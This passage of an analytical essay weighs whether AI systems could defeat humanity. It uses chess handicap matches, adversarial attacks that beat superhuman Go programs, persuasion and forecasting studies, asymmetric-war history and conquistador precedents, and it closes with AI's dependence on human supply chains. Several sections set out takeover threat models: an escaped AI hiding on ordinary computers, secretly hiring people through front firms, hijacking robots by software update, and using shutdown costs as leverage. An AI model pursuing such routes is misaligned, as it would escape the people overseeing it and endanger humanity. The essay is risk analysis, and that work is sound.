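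It isn't obvious which side would outnumber the other. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would each count as a unit in a conflict fought through computers. On a physical battlefield, they would count only if they had machines to control, and an AI population with few machines would have to compensate with the quality of each machine.

### Ratings and handicaps

Wars are too rare and too varied for anyone to estimate m from them with much confidence. Games are better in this respect, because the same players meet again and again under the same rules. Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the expected score is

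1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

An Elo rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.91 per game, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 0.91 could mean 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses in 100 games.

Elo's formula uses the difference between two ratings, and it is equivalent to the ratio form with m = 1 if every 400 points multiply a player's strength by ten. Taking logarithms of the strengths always converts between the two forms. Whether ratios or differences matter therefore depends partly on the units, and capability has no natural unit. Calling an AI "twice as capable" implies nothing about p until someone has measured how often the AI wins.

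Ordinary games between people and the best chess programs are no longer informative. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report on a handicap match, puts the program Leela Chess Zero at about 3,600 Elo points and the strongest human, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,833. Carlsen would score about 1% against Leela by Elo's formula. Leela's operators measure how much material this skill is worth by having the program start without some of its pieces.

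Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes one of the harshest of these tests. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the program's handicap versions, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 games. With three minutes a side, Leela won over 86% of the points in about 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 more games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

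People do much better when they have time to think. In November 2025, 19 club players and masters played slow games against Leela in Jerusalem. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played many of them at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would break even if Leela started without a rook, and one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. In blitz, Leela without a rook won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

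Other matches fit this pattern. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost blitz matches to Leela 14 to 2 with an extra knight and 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. He drew an even faster match with an extra queen. VnExpress reported that the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then 60, beat Leela 4.5 to 3.5 in slow chess with an extra knight.

If Leela plays at 3,600 with all its pieces and at 2,400 without a rook, the rook is worth 1,200 points, or a thousandfold difference in strength on the ratio scale. That figure is probably too high, because Leela was moving quickly in Jerusalem and would have played below its full rating. Still, an extra rook and enough time to think cancel a very large disadvantage in skill.

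Leela can overcome a missing rook only because people make mistakes. In Jerusalem, only players with an accuracy of at least 97%, as judged by another chess program, beat it, and players with 90 to 92% sometimes lost. Some positions are simple enough for a beginner to play without mistakes, and no program with only a king left can checkmate anyone. A weaker side can therefore protect itself by keeping its task simple, if the stronger side lets it.

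Practice at unequal contests helps too. In March 2024 the standard version of Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7 to 3. A later version built for handicap games beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5 to 4.5. The program's rating from equal games did not reliably predict how well it could play from a disadvantage.

### Weak programs that beat strong ones

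Elo's formula gives each player a single number, which implies that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will beat the third even more reliably. Researchers have found an exception in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. This adversary trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

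Human amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by steering it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. Human experts learned the trick and used it against several superhuman programs without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that fix and two others. The retrained KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but a new version of the attack, with a bigger ring, beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

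For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the training had helped. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

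These results suggest that a weaker side can keep a minimum chance of winning that doesn't depend on luck. A side that is far better on average can still have a gap in its understanding that a much weaker opponent can exploit repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules are fixed and each player has few possible moves.

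How far this helps humans depends on how much they can practise against the AI. The adversaries could play as many practice games as they needed against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A company with a copy of its own AI system can test it in much the same way, and might find a weakness before any conflict starts. People facing an AI that had escaped and kept learning would have few chances to practise, and a failed attempt might be their last. Defending against any one known attack also turned out to be easy, so a trick that worked once might not work again.

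### Does intelligence keep paying off?

If a more capable side can always find a better move, its chance of winning, p, should keep rising with capability. Hidden information is one of several features of the real world that might stop this. A perfect poker player still can't see the other hands, and a perfect military planner may not know which officers will obey an order. Good spying can reduce this ignorance, but the planner then depends on access to secrets as well as on reasoning ability.

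Chaotic systems set another limit, because tiny errors grow until a forecast is worthless. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend its useful range by only about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days would require making the measurements a thousand times more precise again.

Physical experiments also take time, a point Pimpale collected from sceptics. If a weapons project spends half its time on design and half on tests, a machine that does the design work instantly only halves the total. If tests take a tenth of the time, the same machine cuts the total to a tenth. So how much faster thinking helps depends on how much time a project spends on tests, and an AI might also shorten that time through better simulations or by running many tests at once.

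People who expect high returns to intelligence can accept all three limits but object that these limits apply only to playing a given game better, and a capable side can change the game. Aircraft designers, for example, build wings that tolerate gusts of wind, so they don't need to predict each gust. Research can produce a weapon or defence that nobody had before, whereas a chess player can't invent new pieces. Persuasion can change how strong the two sides are. If two sides have 100 supporters each and ten people switch, the totals become 110 and 90, so each switch changes the gap by two.

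Each side of this dispute is right about some tasks. Better thinking soon stops helping when chance or missing information decides the result. It may help a great deal when a side can find a new option that gives it a large advantage, at least until resources or the need for testing limit further progress. Researchers have recently compared AI systems with highly skilled people on two real-world tasks, persuasion and forecasting.

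### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

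Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead disappeared.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could supply. In the first experiment, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Per word, the AI did no better than a well-prepared person, which is some evidence for diminishing returns to skill. In a real conflict, though, nobody could make an AI write slowly, and it could hold millions of such conversations at once.

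AI persuasion affected behavior as well as stated opinions. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. But a donation is a small request, and the people in these studies had agreed to have a conversation. An AI that needed an engineer to hand over the controls of a power station would be asking for much more, from someone who might have orders not to talk to it.

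### Forecasting

Forecasters have to deal directly with hidden information and chance, and AI systems have only recently caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

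In September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judged them to be close.

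More skilled people can predict further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. If AI systems extended that range by another factor of five, they would have a real advantage in planning a conflict. But AI systems have matched top forecasters for only a few months, so nobody can yet tell whether they will pull ahead or stop near the same point.

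Football is an example of a contest in which luck matters a great deal. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models predict all 104 matches of the tournament before they were played. The models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. None beat the betting market on the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, and all four lost money betting against the market.

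A second experiment on the same tournament, *WorldCup Arena* (2026) by Wang, Bian and colleagues, used six models. Their accuracy depended on how lopsided a match was and collapsed in the closest matches, even though the models had the most detailed briefings for those.

Both football studies fit the idea that close contests have a large element of luck that analysis can't remove, though neither rules out that a much better forecaster would beat the market. But the models only predicted the matches and couldn't influence them. A side in a conflict can also act, and it may not need to predict a close fight if it can make the fight one-sided. Success at forecasting is therefore a poor measure of how much capability could raise p.

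### From closed games to open conflict

Skill is unusually decisive in chess and Go because both players can see the whole board and know exactly what counts as winning, and neither can hide pieces, bring in an ally or refuse to play. Programs can also practise millions of times under the same rules as the real contest. An AI preparing for war with humanity would have to practise in simulations, which might be wrong about the things that mattered most.

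Other features of chess make skill less decisive than it might be in a war. Leela can't develop a new piece, disable its opponent's clock or get an opposing piece to change sides. The handicap matches measure how much skill can do with fixed resources, but much of the case for AI dominance rests on the claim that skill could be used to acquire more. A value of m from chess can't be applied to war, where it could be too high or too low.

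Games also provide evidence about only one of the four conditions for absolute superiority. A player who wins with a king and a single pawn gets the same full point as one who hasn't lost a piece, so a high score doesn't mean that the winner lost few pieces. Checkmate also ends the game even if the loser has other pieces left. In a war, the remaining forces could go on fighting, as the weaker side has done in many wars between unequal states.

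## What past conflicts between very unequal sides show

When the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, it had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969. But the war continued, and in 1973 the Americans withdrew without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam they had fought for.

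### How often the stronger side loses

Arreguín-Toft compared Vietnam with about 170 other wars between very unequal sides, fought from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if that side was still at least five times as strong. By this measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. But a state could meet the threshold with only 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about ten, and half of that is five.

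The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, but that figure overstates its outright victories because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. If a side five times as strong wins 70% of the time, the decisiveness (m) in the ratio form of the contest success function is only about 0.5. It is lower still if the typical gap was wider.

Weaker sides have also won more often over time. They won only four of the wars on his list that began before 1850, or about one in eight. Two of the four were Greece's war of independence and Britain's first war in Afghanistan. Weaker sides won about a third of the later wars, and their results improved most after 1950.

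Arreguín-Toft argues that the stronger side loses when it picks the wrong strategy for its opponent. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an indirect one aims to destroy its will to fight. For the weaker side, an indirect strategy means guerrilla war, in which fighters avoid pitched battles and rely on a friendly population and a safe place to hide. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians.

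The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which the strategies differed. Wars with differing strategies also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average against 2.69. Arreguín-Toft thinks the delay defeats the stronger side because its leaders have usually promised a quick victory.

The two sides' strategies have differed more often over time, but the increase is too small to explain the whole trend. The last column of this table shows how often the weaker side would have won in each period if only the mix of strategies had changed.

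| Period | Wars in which the strategies differed | Expected victories for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 30% |
| 1950–1998 | 22.2% | 33% |

The expected rate rises by only seven points, and the figure for the first period is about twice the real one. The two sides' strategies differed in only about 22 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of these, but it won about 50 wars in total, so most of its victories came in wars that the theory expects it to lose. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that data are missing for many civil and colonial wars, and that a correlation can't show that strategy decided the outcome.

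Other researchers explain the trend differently. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) attributes it to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, arguing that the way modern forces are structured makes it harder for them to gather information from local people. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes a test of this idea on American and British units in Iraq, which suggested that mechanisation alone is too simple an explanation. *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald, 2013) challenges explanations based on both the structure of armies and the motivation of insurgents, and looks for the origins of the failures in colonial rule.

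The results also depend on when a war's outcome is judged, because a victory that looks complete after a year may not prove permanent. Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, treats Afghanistan in 2002 as a quick American victory. When Richardson (2011) discussed the book in *Book Review*, the United States was still fighting there with no end in sight, and in 2021 the Taliban returned to power.

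### Who can afford to lose

An older explanation is that the weaker side has more at stake. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that the Vietnamese and Algerian rebels could not invade the United States or France. The rebels were fighting a total war, while the great power was fighting a limited one that had to compete with its government's other spending priorities. At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25% of the American population. The United States could have sent many more, but that was politically unacceptable.

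The rebels therefore had to avoid defeat and keep increasing the war's burden on the other side until its public or ruling elite gave up, but they didn't need to destroy the larger army. Henry Kissinger summed this up in 1969 as "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." In 1954 the Vietnamese destroyed a French force at Dien Bien Phu. It was only 3% of the French troops in Indochina, but its loss ended France's will to continue. France had earlier held all of Indochina for more than sixty years with an army of 15,000.

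Mack thinks a long limited war divides the elite of a closed regime as well as that of a democracy. He saw signs of this in Portugal, a dictatorship fighting rebels in three African colonies, and a coup overthrew its government before his article appeared. The Soviet Union, however, crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 without opposition from voters.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a strong state may care a great deal about a small war. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa because it believed control of the region protected the sea route to India, and with it the empire. He agrees that public opinion drove the United States out of Vietnam, but thinks such pressure builds only when victory takes longer than people expected.

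### Small forces that conquered empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, where most of the world's trade took place.

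All three commanded fewer men than their opponents. Kokotajlo credits their success partly to technology and partly to cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents hadn't.

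Steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs, helped the Spanish in Mexico win fights in which they were heavily outnumbered. But in 1520 the Aztecs besieged Cortés in the imperial palace, and he lost many of his men fighting his way out of the city.

When Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Under Lanchester's square law, the Spaniards alone would have needed at least 6,400 times the fighting quality of their opponents. The allies made the two armies roughly similar in size, so a modest advantage in weapons could decide the battle. These allies came from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule, though some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs and others changed sides more than once.

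Smallpox spread between the two battles for the capital, so its effect is hard to separate from the alliance's. Matthew Barnett and other readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the role of disease. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

If disease had killed nine in ten Aztec warriors, at least 8,000 would still have remained to face 1,000 Spaniards. This gives some support to the view that disease alone doesn't explain the Spanish victory. But an epidemic that severe could also wreck an army's leadership and supplies, which a count of survivors doesn't measure. Afonso succeeded without the help of plague or civil war, though his aims were narrower and he had better ships.

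The conquerors did not have absolute superiority in any of the three conquests. Cortés won, but with heavy losses. In Peru, rebels under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish needed about forty years to secure the country. Afonso captured ports but did not conquer the empires inland.

All three also depended on local allies, as the British East India Company did at Plassey in 1757, when Robert Clive persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides. An AI population without soldiers of its own might win in a similar way. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers then turning out to be in charge. The human allies would have leverage during the fighting but might soon lose it, just as the Spanish broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them.

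### The attempts nobody remembers

People remember Cortés because he won. If a hundred small expeditions set out and five conquered something, a history of those five would make conquest look easy. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and replies that three conquerors from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades of each other, are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser ones followed. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he thinks there can't have been many failures against comparable targets. He adds that he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, and found him by looking for a third case he expected to exist.

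That search is weak evidence because he looked for a success instead of listing expeditions and counting how many failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition survived. Narváez had much the same equipment and background as Cortés, though he wasn't attacking an empire. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513.

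Kokotajlo concludes only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large territory, and one genuine case is enough to support that. A low success rate could still matter for AI if there were many attempts. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an early failure would make people more wary.

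The war statistics have a selection problem too. Arreguín-Toft includes only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out peoples who surrendered at once or were overrun with little fighting. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side that knows it will lose should prefer almost any settlement to a war, so hopeless cases are the most likely to be missing. The famous conquests make a small AI force look too strong, and the war statistics may also overstate the chances of outnumbered humans.

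### What would carry over to AI

Guerrilla war leaves the fighters' farms and families in the enemy's hands, so it depends on the enemy's restraint. In March 1900, after the British had captured one of their capitals, the Boer commanders were almost evenly divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in their choice to fight on. The British won the war after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the combatant deaths on both sides combined.

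Barbarism can still fail politically. French forces defeated the rebels in the city of Algiers in 1957 partly by using torture, but the torture turned French opinion against the war, and France gave up Algeria in 1962. An AI indifferent to people would have no voters to turn against it. It would also have nowhere to withdraw to if its data centres were in the territory it was fighting over. If it expected people to delete it after a defeat, the war would be total for both sides, and Mack's explanation of why weak sides win would no longer apply. His explanation might still apply to an AI with modest aims, or to one that depended on human helpers who could refuse to continue.

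The outcome depends as much on what the stronger side wants from a territory as on its restraint. The Spanish in Mexico and Peru wanted labour, and the East India Company wanted taxes. Both needed a living population, although this did little to protect people's freedom. British settlers in Australia mainly wanted land, which they seized, and their arrival devastated the Aboriginal population. Guerrilla war is a poor defence against an enemy that wants the land empty, since the population that hides and feeds the fighters is the target. An AI that needed human workers would be more like the Spanish, and one that needed only space and energy would be more like the settlers.

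Humans could also be the stronger side in such a war. An AI that had escaped from its developer might hide on ordinary computers and rely on people who profited from its services to protect it. In the nineteenth century, Russia defeated the mountain peoples of the Caucasus partly by cutting down the forests in Chechnya that sheltered their fighters. The equivalent against an AI would be to shut down or wipe a large part of the world's computers. Because humans depend on those computers, they might hesitate long enough for the AI to improve.

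Weaker sides have also needed time to learn. Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China became a model for rebels in Vietnam, Algeria and Cuba. Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, modernised its army and economy before any of them conquered it. The Aztecs had only two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital. People attacked by an AI without warning might have far less time, though they could prepare if weaker systems had tried and failed first.

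In all these wars, both sides were human, so neither faced an opponent much better than any human at planning and research. The sides differed in numbers, weapons, organisation and experience, and the weaker side could narrow some of these gaps by copying its opponent. Arreguín-Toft's measure of strength doesn't include skill. The historical record shows that greater resources often fail to bring victory, and that a modest advantage in skill can sometimes make up for having fewer resources.

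### Ants and horses

Capability gaps between species are larger, and the stronger side's behaviour varies widely. Humans have never tried to kill every ant, because that would take a lot of effort and bring little benefit, so ants survive without being able to bargain. But a species can be wiped out without provoking anyone. Rats that travelled on ships have driven island birds to extinction, though the sailors had no quarrel with the birds. Being useful gives no lasting protection either, as horse numbers declined after the car arrived.

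## Who depends on whom for electricity, chips and machines

People can cut off the supplies AI depends on, because they still run every stage of its supply chain, from the mines to the data centres. Horses had no such control over the fuel for the cars that replaced them. How long this control protects people depends on how quickly machines can take over the work and how much people come to rely on AI in the meantime.

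### What AI needs to keep running

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need a constant supply of electricity and cooling. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a single large AI site can draw as much power as a city. Most of that power comes from public grids, and diesel generators can typically provide backup for a day or two.

The table gives rough guesses of how long an AI population could keep going if people stopped doing one kind of work and everything else carried on.

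| What AI needs | Who provides it today | How long AI could manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operators, repair crews, gas and coal workers | Days to weeks on most grids, longer with its own solar or hydroelectric power |
| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps, chillers and water supplies | Weeks to months, until the equipment breaks down |
| Data centres | Technicians who replace failed parts, and builders | Months to years, with falling capacity |
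| New chips | Engineers and factory workers in several countries | Several years, until the old chips fail |
| Materials and machinery | Miners, chemical workers, toolmakers, drivers and ships' crews | Months to years, until stocks run out |

New chips are probably the hardest of these to make without people. Making an advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips for AI, employs more than 80,000 people. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the only machines that can print the finest circuits, employs more than 40,000 and buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

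If a tenth of an AI population's chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, 59% would be left after five years and 12% after twenty. An AI's independence therefore depends on the period considered. With its own solar farm, it might do nearly all its usual work in the first week after people disappeared and very little twenty years later. Mohseni's model gives independence a single value, so it leaves out this change over time.

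An AI that destroyed human society before it could supply its own electricity, chips and machines would destroy itself too, probably within weeks if it relied on a public grid. Any AI whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have a strong reason not to do this. That reason wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether it survived, but even that AI would have to keep running long enough to complete its attack.

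This requirement appears in a study of extinction risk by three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. They thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction from disease or climate change.

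Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: that objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to operate without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the collapse of society. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and to kill them too, an AI would have to keep operating after power stations had lost their staff.

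In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, one writer argues that an AI that had gained control over people could make them do whatever work it needed. It would have no reason to hurry, since they would be unlikely to regain control. On this view, an AI could take power while it still depended on people and build their replacements afterwards.

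### People instead of robots

An AI without robots could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or forcing them. Paying them might be the easiest. Many employees already receive their instructions and wages through a computer and never meet the company's owner. An AI with money could hire people through a firm with human directors, and most of the staff might not know they were working for an AI.

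Skilled workers would have more leverage than unskilled ones, but an AI might not need their skills. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, imagines superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. If this worked, an electrician with years of training would be competing with anyone who could hold a phone and follow instructions. The AI would still need people, but not any particular person, so each would have little leverage.

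Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers rises. If each of 1,000 workers has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one exposes it that year. After an open takeover, secrecy would no longer matter, but the AI would have to worry about strikes and sabotage. It could use some people to guard the others, but that would give the guards leverage over the AI.

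By relying on people, the AI would avoid destroying itself, but it would have to keep a large population alive and maintain the farms, houses and hospitals those people need.

An AI might also take over machines that people have already bought. RAND warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a physical presence. It also expects robots to bring more benefit than risk in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. Most of today's industrial robots stand in one place and repeat a few movements. An AI that hijacked a welding robot could damage a car factory but couldn't use the robot to repair a power line.

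### How quickly could machines take over the work?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 must have replaced old ones. Robots wear out as chips do, so an AI that took over the existing stock would soon need factories to renew it. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 robots for professional work outside factories, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

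According to IFR, there are on average 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66. Even Singapore, which has the second-highest ratio in the world, has only 873 per 10,000, or about one for every 11. But the ratio can rise quickly. In China it grew by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*.

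Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) watching for an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this could plausibly happen between 2031 and 2036. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that it might never happen. They disagree about what humanoid robots can do, whether anyone would profit from making AI fully self-sufficient, and how much depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that workers have never written down.

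The case for a fast transition is that robots could help build more robots. If the present stock kept growing by 9% a year, it would take about 61 years to reach a billion robots, fewer than a third as many as the world's workers. If it doubled every year, it would take less than eight years. Doubling that often would require robots that could do most of the work of building and running factories, which today's robots can't do.

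Kokotajlo thinks better AI could supply the missing ability. In Rodriguez's account of his argument, a data centre full of superintelligent systems would control the movements of robots much like today's best ones as they welded, screwed and built. Governments and companies would face great pressure to allow this, because the first to have an economy run this way would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Kokotajlo expects this to end in human extinction by default, because the AI could then pursue its goals better without people.

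Wartime production gives some idea of how fast industry can grow under such pressure. American factories built about 26,000 aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled roughly every 19 months. But those factories could draw on workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy. A robot economy trying to replace everyone would have to expand all of these together. If robot factories could double every year while electricity supply grew by a tenth, a shortage of electricity would soon slow the factories.

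Several things could cause a long delay. Humanoid robots, which are best suited to workplaces designed for people, have yet to prove efficient in real ones, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*. An AI also can't read tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, although it might learn it by watching workers or by trial and error. Companies can profit from automating common tasks, but they have much less incentive to automate rare and awkward ones. A mining company, for example, has little reason to pay for a mine that could keep operating if humans died out.

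Suppose making chips takes 100 essential tasks and machines can do 99 of them. A company would call that 99% automation, but the factory would produce nothing without people. Robots could therefore do most of the work for years while AI's long-run independence stayed near zero. That independence could then rise suddenly when machines mastered the final task.

However, an AI population wouldn't need to reproduce the whole modern economy. It could do without clothes, restaurants and most farming. It could make older, simpler chips, which are slow and use a lot of power but need less elaborate machinery, and stockpile whatever it couldn't yet make. This could bring self-sufficiency forward by years, but the result might be a small population with a few vulnerable factories. It could survive if people vanished, but surviving would be much harder if people were trying to destroy it.

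The robot figures show that AI depends heavily on people today and that, at the current growth in robot numbers, this would take decades to change. They don't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee, because better AI might well cause the sharp acceleration that Cotra's estimate requires. But robots have not yet run a complete supply chain, which is the crucial step.

### When people can't afford to switch AI off

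Humans also depend on AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that as AI becomes part of essential services, a serious failure could disrupt many of them at once. Deliberately switching the AI off could have much the same effect.

A port that handles 40 ships a day might bring in AI to schedule them. At first the staff who used to schedule ships are still there, so the managers can turn the system off and lose almost nothing. Ten years later the port handles 100 ships a day with AI, and local factories keep small stocks because deliveries are so reliable. Going back to the old methods would cut traffic by 60 ships a day. If the old staff had retired and nobody had trained replacements, the port might have to close.

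Each step is reasonable for the people who take it. A port that pays for a second set of schedulers has higher costs than one that doesn't, and may lose customers. Electricity became essential to modern life in a similar way, without anyone deciding that it should, and no government could now switch it off for a month.

This gives AI leverage even if it never makes a threat. In terms of Fearon's model, humans are the stronger side, and the damage from a shutdown is their cost of fighting. People could be almost certain to win and still tolerate a system that wasted or misused much of what they gave it, because turning it off would be worse.

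Planners need to know whether escape from such a position is still possible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, he recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI would have fewer ways to attack. The port could build resilience cheaply by running without AI for one day a month, which would keep some people in practice and show how much a longer shutdown would cost.

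### Losing control without a fight

Humans could also lose control without AI systems attacking or trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and all three have always needed human work and thought. The researchers consider this need the more important reason, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

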